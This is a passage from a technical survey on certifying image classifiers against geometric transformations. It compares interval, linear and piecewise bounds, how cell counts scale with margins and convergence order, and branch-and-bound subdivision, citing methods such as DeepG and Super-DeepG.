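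This works best for changes of colour. A change in saturation, for example, multiplies each pixel's colour by a factor between 0 and 1, which ordinary ReLU neurons can represent exactly as ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), where s is the new saturation. For changes in hue, measured on a scale from 0 to 6, pixel intervals certified an average shift of 0.028 for one CIFAR-10 network. The extra layers raised this to 0.347, and dividing the range raised it to 0.974. A grid search found shifts that changed the network's answer at 1.456 on average, so the true average limit was at most 1.456.

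Whole-pixel translations need no bounds because there are only finitely many of them. Mohapatra and colleagues ran the network on each one.

Rotation is harder because an original pixel's weight in a given rotated pixel is zero at most angles and rises and falls within a narrow range, a shape that straight lines fit badly. The verifier can divide the range of angles and certify each part separately, which Mohapatra and colleagues call explicit splitting. They estimated that this alone would take about 40,000 parts to give good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

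They reduced that number with implicit splitting. The verifier divides a segment into subsegments, computes each neuron's input range on every subsegment, and then merges the ranges. If a neuron's input lies between −1 and 0.5 in one subsegment and between 0.2 and 1.5 in another, the merged range is −1 to 1.5. The verifier uses the merged ranges to build a single linear relaxation for the whole segment, so the segment still gets one certificate. The merged ranges are usually narrower than ranges computed directly for the whole segment, and the computationally intensive part of the calculation happens once instead of once per subsegment.

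On a convolutional MNIST network, the method certified rotations up to 0.17° on average without splitting. With explicit segments of 0.5°, each implicitly divided into 100 parts, it certified up to 43.3° on average, while a grid search found errors at 48.0°. The gap was much wider for a small CIFAR-10 network, where the method certified up to 10.7° on average and the grid search found errors at 30.8°.

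These angles are not directly comparable with the certified rates of other methods. Mohapatra and colleagues tested each image against one randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier than ruling out every wrong class. Their rotation also blends pixels according to straight-line distance instead of using bilinear interpolation, so the certificates cover slightly different images.

Cohen and colleagues attribute much of the looseness in Semantify-NN and the Fast Geometric Verifier to bounding each operation in the formula separately, such as the sine, absolute value and maximum. DeepG bounds the curve that the whole formula produces, so errors from bounding individual operations cannot build up in the line it fits.

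### Bounds that bend

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* replaced each of DeepG's straight lines with several. The method divides the segment into parts and fits a lower line to the samples in each part, while keeping the line below all samples in the segment. The lower bound at any angle is the highest of these lines, and the upper bound is the lowest of the corresponding upper lines. Like DeepG, the method uses a Lipschitz constant to shift both bounds.

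In the example of the pixel that brightens and then darkens, two upper lines follow the rise and fall exactly. The lower bound stays flat at 0.2 because the highest of several lines can bend only upwards. The benefit therefore depends on the shape of the curve, and is greatest for curves with one sharp bend and smaller for curves with many.

The argument for this method is that adding a line takes less computation than splitting a segment. Each split requires another run of the network verifier, which can take minutes if the verifier is tight, whereas each added line requires one more small linear program per pixel. On one convolutional MNIST network, with rotations up to 10° and no splitting of the range, two lines per bound certified 48% of 50 images, compared with 20% for one line. On a small two-layer network, with rotations up to 5°, two lines certified 28% and one line 26%.

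Part of the improvement over DeepG came from a better network verifier, VENUS. For MNIST rotations from −30° to 30°, DeepG's rate was 87.8%. VENUS with straight-line bounds raised it to 90.8%, and switching to bent bounds raised it to 92.9%. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark that combined rotation and shearing, the corresponding rates were 54.2%, 65.0% and 66.0%, so almost all of the gain there came from the verifier.

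### Linear bounds without a solver or a search

DeepG's bounds were tight, but it was too slow for many segments. It solved a linear program for every pixel and searched for the shift one split at a time. In April 2026, Cohen and colleagues published Super-DeepG, which replaces both steps with formulas that a GPU can evaluate for all pixels at once.

They proved that the best lower line always touches at least one sample. A line that touched none could move up by half its smallest distance from the samples and still be below all of them, which would reduce the average distance. Super-DeepG therefore finds the best line through each sample and keeps the best of these. To stay below the other samples, a line's slope must be no greater than the slope from the chosen sample to any sample on its right, and no less than the slope to any sample on its left. The average distance changes linearly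 with the slope, so the best slope is at one end of this range.

Suppose the brightness is 0.2 at 0°, 0.5 at 1° and 0.6 at 2°. A lower line through the first sample can have a slope of at most 0.2 per degree, or it would pass above the third. With that slope, it also touches the third sample and lies 0.1 below the middle one. No lower line can pass through the middle sample, because it would need a slope of at least 0.3 to stay below the first sample and at most 0.1 to stay below the third. The line from 0.2 to 0.6 is therefore the best one, and DeepG's solver would find the same line.

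For the shift, Super-DeepG cuts the segment into N equal inner pieces and evaluates all the midpoints together. If w is the width of the segment, L the Lipschitz constant and ε the tolerance, choosing

N ≥ L·w / (2ε)

makes the shift at least as precise as DeepG's. In the MNIST tests, the largest Lipschitz constant of any pixel was about 0.5 per degree, so a one-degree segment with a tolerance of 0.001 needs about 250 pieces. DeepG's search could often manage with fewer, but it has to choose them one after another.

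The method also works for transformations with more than one parameter. Translation has two, so the program fits planes through three samples instead of fitting lines. It divides each parameter range into N parts, giving N² inner pieces.

#### What the experiments found

Cohen and colleagues compared the two programs on networks that Balunović and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples, using the first 100 test images. They gave both programs the same segments and matched the tolerances.

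For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10° either way, the network classified 74% of images correctly and both programs certified 65%. DeepG took 2,390 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 7.6. For MNIST translations of up to one pixel in each direction, both certified 98%, with DeepG taking 461 seconds and Super-DeepG 1.3. Super-DeepG certified slightly more images in some of the other tests, such as 75% instead of 69% for CIFAR-10 changes in size of up to 1%.

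For MNIST rotations from −30° to 30°, the comparison covers all the types of pixel bounds on the same network, which classified 98 of the 100 images correctly:

| Method | Segment length | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Geometric Verifier | 0.0025° | 70% | 2.81 |
| DeepG | 6° | 86% | 48.38 |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 86% | 1.14 |
| Piecewise linear bounds | 6° | 91% | 28.3 |
| DeepG | 1° | 98% | 210.72 |
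| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98% | 0.40 |

With segments of 1°, Super-DeepG certified every image that the network classified correctly and was 526 times faster than DeepG. The row for piecewise linear bounds comes from that method's own publication, because Cohen and colleagues could not run the program. The publication gives the segment length as 3° but also reports ten segments, which fits the 6° in the table. Piecewise linear bounds are tighter than linear bounds on segments of equal length, but on this network, linear bounds on shorter segments were faster and more effective.

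The speed-up of 526 times reflects the hardware as well as the method. Super-DeepG ran on a GPU, while DeepG, which cannot use one, ran on a 20-core CPU. Cohen and colleagues note that DeepG was slower on their machine than in its original publication. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* measured 78 seconds per image for DeepG on CIFAR-10 rotations up to 10°, with the same 65% certified. Compared with that figure, Super-DeepG would be about 10 times faster instead of 315, though the settings may have differed.

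Super-DeepG has little advantage on the networks trained for the Fast Geometric Verifier. On MNIST, it certified nearly the same share of images as the interval method, but it took 0.17 seconds per image, while the interval method took 0.002 seconds.

Super-DeepG also handled a network for TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) that had not been trained for geometric robustness. The network classified 59% of the images correctly. For rotations of up to ±5°, Super-DeepG certified 18% in 3.7 seconds per image, using segments of 0.02°. The Fast Geometric Verifier reached 10% before it ran out of memory. For scaling and shearing, the two methods' results were within a percentage point of each other.

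### Camera motion and perspective

A rotation within the image plane is a poor model of a camera that turns or moves. If a car's camera turns to the side, one edge of a traffic sign grows and the other shrinks. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel et al., 2026) extended piecewise linear bounds to such changes of perspective.

A homography is the rule that maps one view of a flat surface to another. It differs from a rotation or shear in that it divides the coordinates by the depth of the point, so that distant parts look smaller. Suppose a camera with focal length f, measured in pixels, turns sideways by an angle ψ. For a pixel at horizontal distance a from the image centre, the source point in the original image is at the distance

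f · tan(ψ + arctan(a/f))

The tangent goes to infinity when the angle in brackets reaches 90°, so no Lipschitz constant exists near that angle. In the experiments, this would happen only for turns of 72° or more, far outside the ranges tested. Within those ranges, Durand and colleagues derived limits on the slope, then fitted and shifted the bounds as before.

The formula is exact for any scene if the camera only rotates. If the camera also changes position, the formula requires a roughly flat scene, such as a road sign or a runway, with nothing between it and the camera.

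The team tested networks from the annual competition for neural network verifiers on 100 images from each of three datasets. For rolls of up to 5°, which amount to ordinary rotations, VENUS certified 61% of the MNIST images and 69% of the CIFAR-10 images. It certified 5% and 10% when the camera tilted up or down by up to 5°, and 25% and 7% when the camera turned sideways. For shifts of up to one metre, it certified 50% to 73% of the MNIST images and 21% to 83% of the CIFAR-10 images, depending on the direction.

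For German traffic signs, no image passed verification for any of the six motions. Verification took almost an hour and a half on average, and 178 runs timed out, compared with two for CIFAR-10 and none for MNIST. A timeout doesn't show whether the network is robust, and neither does a violation, because VENUS searches all the images that the pixel bounds allow, including some that no camera motion would produce. The networks could therefore still have some robustness despite the 0% rate, although Durand and colleagues point out that they are also fragile under simple pixel noise.

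On MNIST, the certified rate fell from 76% for rotations of up to 1° to 25% for up to 5° and zero for up to 10°. Durand and colleagues say the usual remedy is to divide the range into smaller intervals, but they appear to have verified each range whole. Dividing the ranges would multiply the computing time, and calculating the pixel bounds alone already took about 31 minutes per CIFAR-10 image on a laptop.

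The rule for filling in the edges of the image also affects how many images can be certified. When the camera turns, part of the new view lies outside the original image. For turns of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, the team certified 34% of images when the program filled that part with black and 42% when it repeated the border pixels.

They also tested a classifier that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is visible. It had not been trained for robustness. The method certified 16% of the test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1°.

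### Objects that move separately

All these methods transform the whole image at once, but in many scenes each object moves differently. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) studies networks that control a machine using images. One of its examples is the Acrobot, a simulated robot with two linked arms.

Estornell and colleagues give each arm its own image and a mask that marks which pixels belong to it. The joint angles determine how each image moves. The first arm rotates about a fixed point. The second rotates about its joint, and the program also shifts it to the end of the first arm. For a range of joint angles, such as 45° to 50° for the first arm and 10° to 13° for the second, they compute DeepG-style lines for the colours and the mask of each arm.

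They then put the scene back together by blending each object with whatever is behind it. Suppose a black arm moves across a white background, and the arm's mask value at one pixel lies between 0.7 and 0.9. The background contributes the remaining 0.1 to 0.3, so the pixel's brightness lies in that range.

The verifier uses the bounds on the image to bound the network's command to the motor, then uses the command bounds to compute a set containing every state the robot can be in one time step later. It repeats the calculation for as many steps as needed. It can divide a range of starting positions into cells here too.

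### Point clouds

Laser scanners record a scene as a point cloud, a list of points in space. Rotating a point cloud requires no interpolation because each point can move to its exact new position. For a point at distance r from the axis, each coordinate that changes follows the curve r·cos(θ + φ), where φ depends on the starting position. This curve has no kinks, so a verifier can bound it without sampling.

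One way to bound the curve is to take its tangent at the middle of the segment and shift it up and down by r·h²/2, where r is the point's distance from the center of rotation and the segment extends h radians to either side. The curve is never farther than this from the tangent, so both shifted lines are valid bounds. For a point at distance 1, the shift is about 0.00004 on a 1° segment and about 0.004 on a 10° segment. Halving the segment reduces the error to a quarter, so the lines remain close even on fairly long segments, and most of the looseness comes from bounding the network.

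## How the number of cells depends on bound tightness and margin

The number of segments needed for a range depends on the lowest margin, the size of the bound gap at a given segment width, and how fast that gap shrinks as segments get narrower.

### Counting equal cells

Suppose the bound gap in a cell of width w is at most C·wᵖ, where C and p depend on the network, the image and the method. A cell passes if the gap is smaller than the lowest margin m. It is therefore enough that C·wᵖ < m, or

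w < (m/C)^(1/p)

A range of length D then needs about

K = D·(C/m)^(1/p)

equal cells.

We can check this formula with the moving dot example. Over a cell of width w, interval bounds give a lower bound of 0.5 − w on the margin, while the true margin is 0.5. The gap is w, so C = 1 and p = 1, and the formula gives 1 × 1/0.5 = 2 cells. The verifier needs slightly more than the formula gives, because with two equal cells the lower bound is exactly zero, which just fails. Three equal cells are enough.

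That number is sufficient but not always necessary, because most cells have a margin above m and many have a gap below C·wᵖ. Equal cells must be narrow enough for the hardest angle, even if wider ones would work everywhere else.

The exponent p is the convergence order. With p = 1, halving the width halves the gap, and with p = 2 it reduces the gap to a quarter. For the rotation range from −30° to 30°, D is 60. If C is 2 for both kinds of bound, the counts are:

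| Lowest margin | Cells with p = 1 | Cells with p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 85 |
| 0.05 | 2,400 | 380 |

When the margin falls to a twentieth of its original size, the first-order method needs 20 times as many cells and the second-order method needs about 4.5 times as many.

### Why intervals are first order and linear bounds second order

If a pixel's brightness changes by at most 0.04 per degree, its interval is at most 0.04 wide on a one-degree segment and 0.02 on a half-degree segment. A linear layer multiplies these widths by fixed weights, and ReLU never makes an interval wider. The output intervals therefore shrink in proportion to the segment's length, and so does the gap.

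The pixel intervals in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* follow this pattern. Halving the MNIST segments from 0.5° to 0.25° reduced the average width of a pixel's interval from 0.019 to 0.010. On CIFAR-10, shortening the segments to a fifth of their length reduced the interval width by the same factor.

Linear bounds do better because a smooth curve stays close to its tangent near the point where they touch. Over a cell of width w, the tangent at the cell's midpoint differs from the curve by at most M·w²/8, where M is the largest absolute value of the curve's second derivative. The same holds for a smooth activation function, because a narrower cell gives each neuron a narrower range of inputs.

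A method with many steps can lose this advantage at any of them. In *Convergence rate of McCormick relaxations*, Bompadre and Mitsos worked out how the order carries through sums, products and compositions for a family of convex relaxations. They could guarantee a better order than that of the underlying bounds, such as intervals, only if the relaxations of the individual parts have a high pointwise order. An abstract in the *2015 AIChE Annual Meeting Proceedings* measures pointwise convergence by the largest distance between a function and its relaxation in the cell.

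The same reasoning applies to images. If a verifier encloses the pixels in intervals and then uses a linear relaxation for the network, the whole method is still first order. In the moving-dot example, the intervals discard the fact that one pixel darkens as the other brightens, and no later step can recover it.

### Kinks

The argument for second order assumes smooth functions, but ReLU has a kink at zero. If a ReLU's input ranges from −h to h, the upper line is h/2 above the function at zero. Halving the segment halves h and this distance, so the relaxation of that neuron is only first order. A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign throughout the segment is linear there and adds no gap. Narrower segments contain fewer kinks, but the relaxation is still first order on any segment where a neuron's input changes sign.

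Interpolation also adds a kink wherever the source point passes from one square of four pixels to the next. For the pixel ten columns to the right of the centre, this happens 11 times between −30° and 30°. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so nearly every one-degree segment contains a kink for some pixel.

Linear relaxations of real networks should therefore fall between first and second order, because the curved parts contribute a gap that shrinks with w² and the kinks contribute one that shrinks with w. Super-DeepG also shifts its lines by a first-order amount, but this shift is negligible with enough inner pieces.

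### When tighter bounds are worth their cost

Suppose a linear bound takes five times as much computation as an interval bound. At a margin of 1, the looser interval bounds take less computation in total, 120 units against 85 × 5 = 425 for linear bounds. At a margin of 0.05, linear bounds take less, 380 × 5 = 1,900 units against 2,400. The totals are equal at a margin of 0.08. In general, if C is the same for both methods and a linear bound takes k times as much computation as an interval bound, linear bounds take less computation in total when C/m is greater than k².

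With several parameters, the cell counts multiply. If rotation and a second parameter each need 120 cells, the rectangle of combined changes needs 14,400. A third such parameter brings the total to 1,728,000. These figures assume that the gap depends only on the longest side of the cell. If the gaps from two parameters add up, each can use only half the margin. First-order bounds then need 240 cells per parameter, or 57,600 for the rectangle.

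Tight bounds become more useful as parameters are added, because they reduce the number of cells along every axis, while the verifier does the extra computation only once per cell. In the example with two parameters and 14,400 interval cells, linear bounds take less total computation than interval bounds once the margin is below 0.4, compared with 0.08 for one parameter.

The experiments in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* on MNIST confirm that the time follows the product. The cell counts here come from dividing each range by the published cell size:

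| Transformation | Cells | Certified | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 30° | 240 | 94.2% | 0.45 |
| Horizontal and vertical shifts up to 2 pixels | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | 89.8% | 9.0 |
| Scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness | 20 × 80 × 2 × 1 = 3,200 | 92.6% | 4.8 |
| Shearing, rotation, scaling, contrast and brightness | 16 × 64 × 16 × 1 × 1 = 16,384 | 96.3% | 24 |

The time per cell is between 1.4 and 1.9 microseconds in all four tests. Handling five parameters remained practical because the ranges were small (up to 2° of rotation, for example) and the verifier didn't divide contrast or brightness.

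### How cells cluster around the lowest margin

The same counting problem arises in global optimisation, where a program searches for a function's minimum by computing a lower bound on each box and discarding boxes whose bounds are too high for them to contain the minimum. Such programs can spend most of their time on tiny boxes around the minimum, where the function is so flat that they can discard a box only if its bound is very tight. Du and Kearfott analysed this "cluster problem" in 1994. For a verifier, the hardest boxes are those around the point with the lowest margin.

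Suppose the margin near the hardest angle is m + 0.01t², where t is the distance from that angle in degrees, and C is again 2. Consider the stretch where the margin is less than twice its lowest value, divided into cells narrow enough for m:

| Lowest margin | Length of the stretch | First-order cells | Second-order cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.47° | 179 | 28 |
| 0.0005 | 0.447° | 1,789 | 28 |

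As the margin shrinks, the difficult stretch gets shorter. Second-order cells shrink at the same rate, so the number needed to cover the stretch stays constant. First-order cells shrink faster, so the number needed grows. With several parameters, these numbers are raised to the power of the number of parameters.

Wechsung, Schaber and Barton (2014), in *The cluster problem revisited*, confirmed that relaxations need at least second-order convergence to avoid an exponential dependence on the termination tolerance. In certification, the lowest margin corresponds to that tolerance.

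The number of cells also depends on the constant C, so two methods with the same convergence order can need very different numbers. In the example, the number of second-order cells is 2√(C/0.01), so reducing C from 2 to 0.0025 would leave a single cell, whatever the margin. Wechsung and colleagues proved that, in general, there is a threshold for C below which second-order relaxations have no cluster problem.

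First-order bounds are sufficient when the margin has a sharp corner at its lowest point. If the margin rises by 0.2 per degree on both sides of the corner, it is below 2m over a stretch 10m degrees long. First-order cells are m/2 degrees wide, so 20 of them cover the stretch for any m. ReLU networks can have such corners because their outputs have kinks.

Something similar happens when the margin is lowest at the end of the range. If the margin is still falling at 30°, where the rotation stops, its lowest value is on a slope instead of a flat stretch. In optimisation, a limit on the range is a constraint. *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization*, by Barton and Kannan, extended the earlier analyses to problems with constraints.

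### When no number of segments is enough

The formula assumes that the gap disappears as the cell shrinks. This fails if the perturbation set also allows each pixel to change by up to ε at every angle. Even a segment that contains a single angle then contains a whole box of noisy images, and the verifier has a bound gap on that box. If this remaining gap is g, the total gap is at most g + C·wᵖ, and the number of segments becomes

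K = D·(C/(m − g))^(1/p)

Here m is the lowest margin over all rotated images with noise. With m = 0.5, C = 2 and p = 1, the rotation range needs:

| Gap left by the noise | Segments |
|---|---|
| 0 | 240 |
| 0.3 | 600 |
| 0.45 | 2,400 |
| 0.5 or more | no number is guaranteed to suffice |

If the remaining gap at the hardest angle is as large as the margin there, the verifier cannot certify even that one angle. Dividing the range further leaves a shorter segment that still fails, even though the network is robust.

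Dividing the noise is rarely practical. Halving the range of each of the 784 pixels would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes for every segment. Verification instead requires tighter bounds on the network, which can come from splitting cases on individual ReLUs.

### What happens with more interval segments

In an experiment, the certified rate at a given cell width is the share of images whose lowest margin exceeds the gap at that width. Using smaller cells should therefore raise the rate until every robust image is certified.

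Cohen and colleagues tested this with the Fast Geometric Verifier, which uses interval bounds, on networks that had not been trained for it. They started with a coarse division and made the segments ten times narrower at each step. Each entry gives the share of images certified and the seconds per image, and the last column gives the result for Super-DeepG's linear bounds on the same network:

| Test (segments at the first step) | First step | 10× finer | 100× finer | 1,000× finer | 10,000× finer | Linear bounds (segments) |
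|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° (240) | 0%, 0.033 | 58%, 0.30 | 70%, 2.81 | 70%, 28.0 | not tested | 98%, 0.40 (60) |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° (10,000) | 6%, 0.57 | 19%, 5.39 | 23%, 44.4 | 23%, 443 | not tested | 65%, 1.90 (20) |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 1% (400) | 5%, 0.044 | 19%, 0.23 | 24%, 2.02 | 24%, 19.7 | 24%, 166 | 75%, 0.20 (2) |
| CIFAR-10, shearing up to 2% (160) | 3%, 0.034 | 20%, 0.10 | 22%, 0.80 | 23%, 7.54 | 23%, 67.5 | 69%, 0.18 (2) |

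Once there are many segments, the time grows almost in proportion to their number. The certified rate rises at first, then levels off far below the rate for linear bounds.

The formula does not account for this plateau. For pure rotation, the pixel intervals shrink to single points as the segments get narrower, so in exact arithmetic every image with a positive margin should eventually pass. The linear bounds show that many of the uncertified images have a positive margin. Cohen and colleagues do not explain why these images remain uncertified. Rounding may contribute at the finest setting for CIFAR-10 rotations, where a segment of 0.000002° is shorter, in radians, than the spacing between single-precision numbers just below 1. But the MNIST rate stops rising at segments more than 1,000 times as long, so rounding of the angles is unlikely to fully explain the plateau.

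On TinyImageNet, the interval method's plateau was much closer to the linear result. For scaling of up to 2%, the interval method certified 7% with 8,000 segments in 1.8 seconds, 30% with 40,000 in 9.1 seconds and 35% with about 57,000 in 13 seconds. Using about 67,000 segments took 24 seconds without certifying any more, and a slightly finer division ran out of memory. Linear bounds certified 36% with 200 segments in 4.3 seconds. For shearing, the interval method certified 38% with about 13,000 segments in 3 seconds and 47% with 40,000 in 9 seconds, while linear bounds certified 48% with 133 segments in 3.2 seconds.

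For TinyImageNet rotations of up to 5°, memory ran out before the certified percentage leveled off. The interval method certified 1% in 4 seconds with 20,000 segments and 10% in about 10 seconds with 50,000, but could not run with 100,000.

### How training changes the count

On MNIST, 240 interval segments certified none of the 100 test images in the table above. The same 240 segments certified 94.2% of 10,000 images on a network with the same architecture that was trained for interval bounds. The range and verifier were also the same, so the difference came from the weights. This training mainly reduces C in the formula.

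*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* also varied the width of the segments used in training while keeping the certification segments fixed, so certification required no additional cells. For scaling on TinyImageNet, widening the training segments in four steps raised the certified rate from 9.4% to 13.6%, 15.2%, 16.0% and 16.5%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 28.5% to 25.2%. For combined rotation and shearing on CIFAR-10, the certified rate rose from 45.6% to 51.7%, then dropped to 50.8% at the widest setting. Ordinary accuracy at that setting was 66.6%, down from 73.5%.

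The same work recommends making certification segments half as wide as the training segments, and used a fifth of the width for TinyImageNet. Narrowing them to these widths helped, but narrowing them further took longer without noticeably raising the certified rate.

Because this training lowers the number of interval segments needed, it also changes which method is cheaper. Cohen and colleagues adjusted the segment widths until both methods certified almost the same share of images on the networks trained for intervals:

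| Test | Certified (interval / linear) | Interval segments, seconds | Linear segments, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 94.2% / 94.3% | 240, 0.0020 | 30, 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 63.2% / 63.1% | 100,000, 1.04 | 1,600, 0.97 |
| TinyImageNet, rotation up to 5° | 13.1% / 13.0% | 10,000, 0.79 | 125, 1.28 |
| TinyImageNet, shearing up to 2% | 18.7% / 19.4% | 2,000, 0.17 | 40, 0.54 |
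| TinyImageNet, scaling up to 2% | 15.2% / 15.9% | 2,000, 0.16 | 40, 0.48 |

On MNIST, linear bounds needed an eighth as many segments as interval bounds, but each segment took about 680 times as long. On CIFAR-10, they needed about a sixtieth as many and each took about 58 times as long, so the two methods' total times were almost equal. The factor of five in the worked example was therefore too favorable to linear bounds, at least on a GPU that can process thousands of interval segments in parallel.

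### More linear segments, or better bounds in each

For linear bounds, the number of segments mattered more than the other settings. On MNIST rotations, Super-DeepG needed sixty segments instead of ten to certify every correctly classified image. The time rose from 0.13 to 0.40 seconds with ten sampled angles per segment in both cases, although each of the sixty segments also used far fewer inner pieces. Raising the number of inner pieces from 250 to 25,000 helped only marginally. Sampling more than about ten angles made no important difference on 6° segments, and the number of samples made no difference on 0.5° segments.

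Tighter bounds also help less when the segments are already short. Bent bounds more than doubled the certified rate on one MNIST network when the verifier treated the whole rotation range as a single cell. They added only one percentage point on the CIFAR-10 benchmark of rotation and shearing, where each range was cut in half to give four cells. The networks differed, so the comparison is not exact, but *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* attributes the small gain to the small size of the cells. Over a short segment the pixel curves are nearly straight, so adding a second line barely tightens the bound.

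Mohapatra and colleagues varied two kinds of division together in Semantify-NN. Each explicit segment gets its own certificate, while implicit subsegments only tighten the neuron ranges within a segment. Without explicit division, increasing the number of subsegments from one to five and then ten raised the average certified angle from 0.17° to 0.40° and then 0.65° on a convolutional MNIST network, and from 0.008° to 0.021° and then 0.042° on a small CIFAR-10 network.

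They then combined the two on a three-layer MNIST network, using ten images. The entries give the average certified angle:

| Explicit segment | 1 subsegment | 5 subsegments | 10 subsegments | 20 subsegments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3° | 0.27° | 50.0° | 50.1° | 50.2° |
| 0.5° | 0° | 40.0° | 50.0° | 50.2° |
| 1.0° | 0° | 30.2° | 40.0° | 50.2° |
| 1.2° | 0° | 10.6° | 40.0° | 50.0° |
| 2.0° | 0° | 0° | 30.0° | 40.0° |
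| 3.0° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 30.0° |

Most of the averages are close to a multiple of 10°, as we would expect if each of the ten images either failed almost at once or passed all the way to about 50°. The formula predicts this kind of threshold, because an image passes everywhere once the gap is below its lowest margin.

The width of the subsegments largely determined the result. Across all settings, the average reached 50° whenever the subsegments were at most 0.067° wide and never when they were wider. Covering 50° takes 167 explicit segments of 0.3° but only 42 of 1.2°, so implicit division reduced the number of certification runs to a quarter with no loss. At larger widths, implicit division could no longer replace explicit division. With subsegments of 0.15°, explicit segments of 1.5° reached 40° and those of 3° only 30°. Mohapatra and colleagues suggest that the reason is the limit they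 proved for weighted averages of images. They published no running times for these rotation tests.

### Comparing tools

Cohen and colleagues warn that the choice of segment width can make comparisons between tools unfair. On their MNIST network, piecewise linear bounds look better than Super-DeepG if both use ten segments, and worse if Super-DeepG uses sixty.

The comparison between the interval method and DeepG on MNIST rotations in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* has a similar problem. The interval method used 240 segments on a network trained for it, while DeepG used ten segments on its own network and reached a lower rate. With sixty segments, DeepG would have reached the higher rate but taken more than four times as long.

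## Adaptive subdivision by branch and bound

A verifier that uses equal segments spends most of its time on angles that wider segments would have settled. Branch and bound makes cells narrow only where the bounds require it:

1. Put the whole perturbation set on a list as a single cell.
2. Take a cell from the list and compute a lower bound on its margin. If the bound is positive, keep the certificate and go to the next cell.
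3. Otherwise, run the network on one or more inputs from the cell. If any of them has a margin of zero or less, stop and report a violation.
4. If none does, split the cell in two and put both parts on the list.

When the list is empty, the certified cells cover the perturbation set, because every split replaces a cell with two parts that cover it. The local certificates then combine as before.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) showed that several earlier complete verifiers are special cases of this procedure. They differ in how they compute bounds, which cell they take next and how they split it. If the network is robust, the verifier has to settle every cell, so the order matters only when there is a violation. Bunel and colleagues therefore take the cell with the lowest bound first.

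### When the procedure ends

Suppose the lowest margin m over the whole rotation range is positive, and the gap between a cell's computed bound and its true lowest margin shrinks to zero with the cell's width. Then there is some width δ such that every cell narrower than δ has a gap smaller than m. The true lowest margin in such a cell is at least m, so the computed bound is positive and the cell passes without being split. After k halvings, a piece of the 60° range is 60°/2ᵏ wide, which is less than δ for large enough k. For such a k, no piece is halved more than k times, so the procedure ends with at most 2ᵏ cells. The same argument works for several parameters if the splits eventually shorten every side of the cell.

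Interval bounds meet the condition on the gap. *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2018) proved that a network's output interval is at most a constant times as wide as the cell. For a ReLU network, the constant is the product of the norms of the weight matrices. If a cell's width is its longest side, the norm can be the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. With three layers whose norms are each 10, the constant is 1,000, so a cell with a margin of 0.5 is certain to pass if it is narrower than 0.0005. Much wider cells usually pass too, but the proof only needs the constant to be finite.

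The procedure also ends if the lowest margin is negative, say −v, provided the verifier always takes the cell with the lowest bound. Some cell on the list contains the worst input and has a bound of −v or lower, so the verifier only takes cells whose bounds are at most −v. Once such a cell is small enough, the gap is below v/2 and the margin varies by less than v/2 across the cell. Every input in the cell is then a violation, so testing any one of them ends the procedure.

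If the lowest margin is exactly zero, the procedure can run forever. Suppose the margin at angle θ is |θ − 10|/100, which is zero only at 10°. Even with exact bounds, the segment containing 10° has a lower bound of zero, so it never passes. Testing midpoints never finds the zero, because repeatedly halving the range from −30° to 30° never puts a midpoint at exactly 10°. After 20 halvings, the undecided segment is about 0.00006° wide and still has to be split.

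Such a margin would be a rare coincidence in image classification, but some control problems always have one. To prove that a controller brings a machine to rest, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the rest state, positive everywhere else and falls at every time step. The margin is the size of that fall, which is zero at the rest state. In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance, such as a millionth, in the inequality the verifier must prove. Xiang and colleagues' program instead returns "uncertain" when a cell becomes narrower than a chosen width.

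### A margin with two ReLUs

The margin 0.3 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) equals 0.3 for every x between −1 and 1 because the two ReLU terms cancel. A verifier that bounds the two ReLUs separately does not account for this cancellation.

On a cell from a to b, interval bounds give 0.3 + ReLU(a) − ReLU(b). Halving every cell that fails leads to these results:

| Round | Cells | Lower bound in each |
|---|---|---|
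| 1 | −1 to 1 | −0.7 |
| 2 | −1 to 0; 0 to 1 | 0.3; −0.7 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.5; 0.5 to 1 | −0.2; −0.2 |
| 4 | the four quarters of 0 to 1 | 0.05 |

The verifier checks nine cells and ends with five. The left half passes immediately because both ReLUs are zero there, so the verifier splits only the right half further.

Linear relaxation also fails on the whole range. The upper line for the subtracted ReLU is 0.5(x + 1), and the lower line for the added one is αx. The margin is therefore at least −0.2 + (α − 0.5)x, and the best choice, α = 0.5, gives −0.2. After one cut at zero, each ReLU is linear on both sides, so the bounding lines equal the function. The ReLU terms then cancel, and both cells pass with a bound of 0.3, for a total of three cells examined, including the original range.

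The cut doesn't have to be exactly at the kink. On a cell from −a to b that contains zero, the gap is ab/(a + b), so cutting at 0.1 leaves a gap of about 0.09 in the left cell, well below the margin of 0.3. Any cut between about −0.43 and 0.43 would have worked.

### What adaptive division saves

Suppose the margin of the rotated "3" is 0.1 + 0.1|θ|, which is lowest for the upright digit and reaches 3.1 at both ends of the range. Suppose also that the gap in a segment of width w is 2w. Equal segments then have to be narrower than 0.05°, so covering the range takes about 1,200 of them.

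If each segment is instead as wide as its own margin allows, its width near θ is about 0.05 + 0.05|θ|. The number of segments is then

K ≈ ∫ dθ / (0.05 + 0.05|θ|), from −30 to 30, = 40 ln 31 ≈ 137

The exact number is slightly higher, at about 142, because the end of a segment nearer to 0° limits its width.

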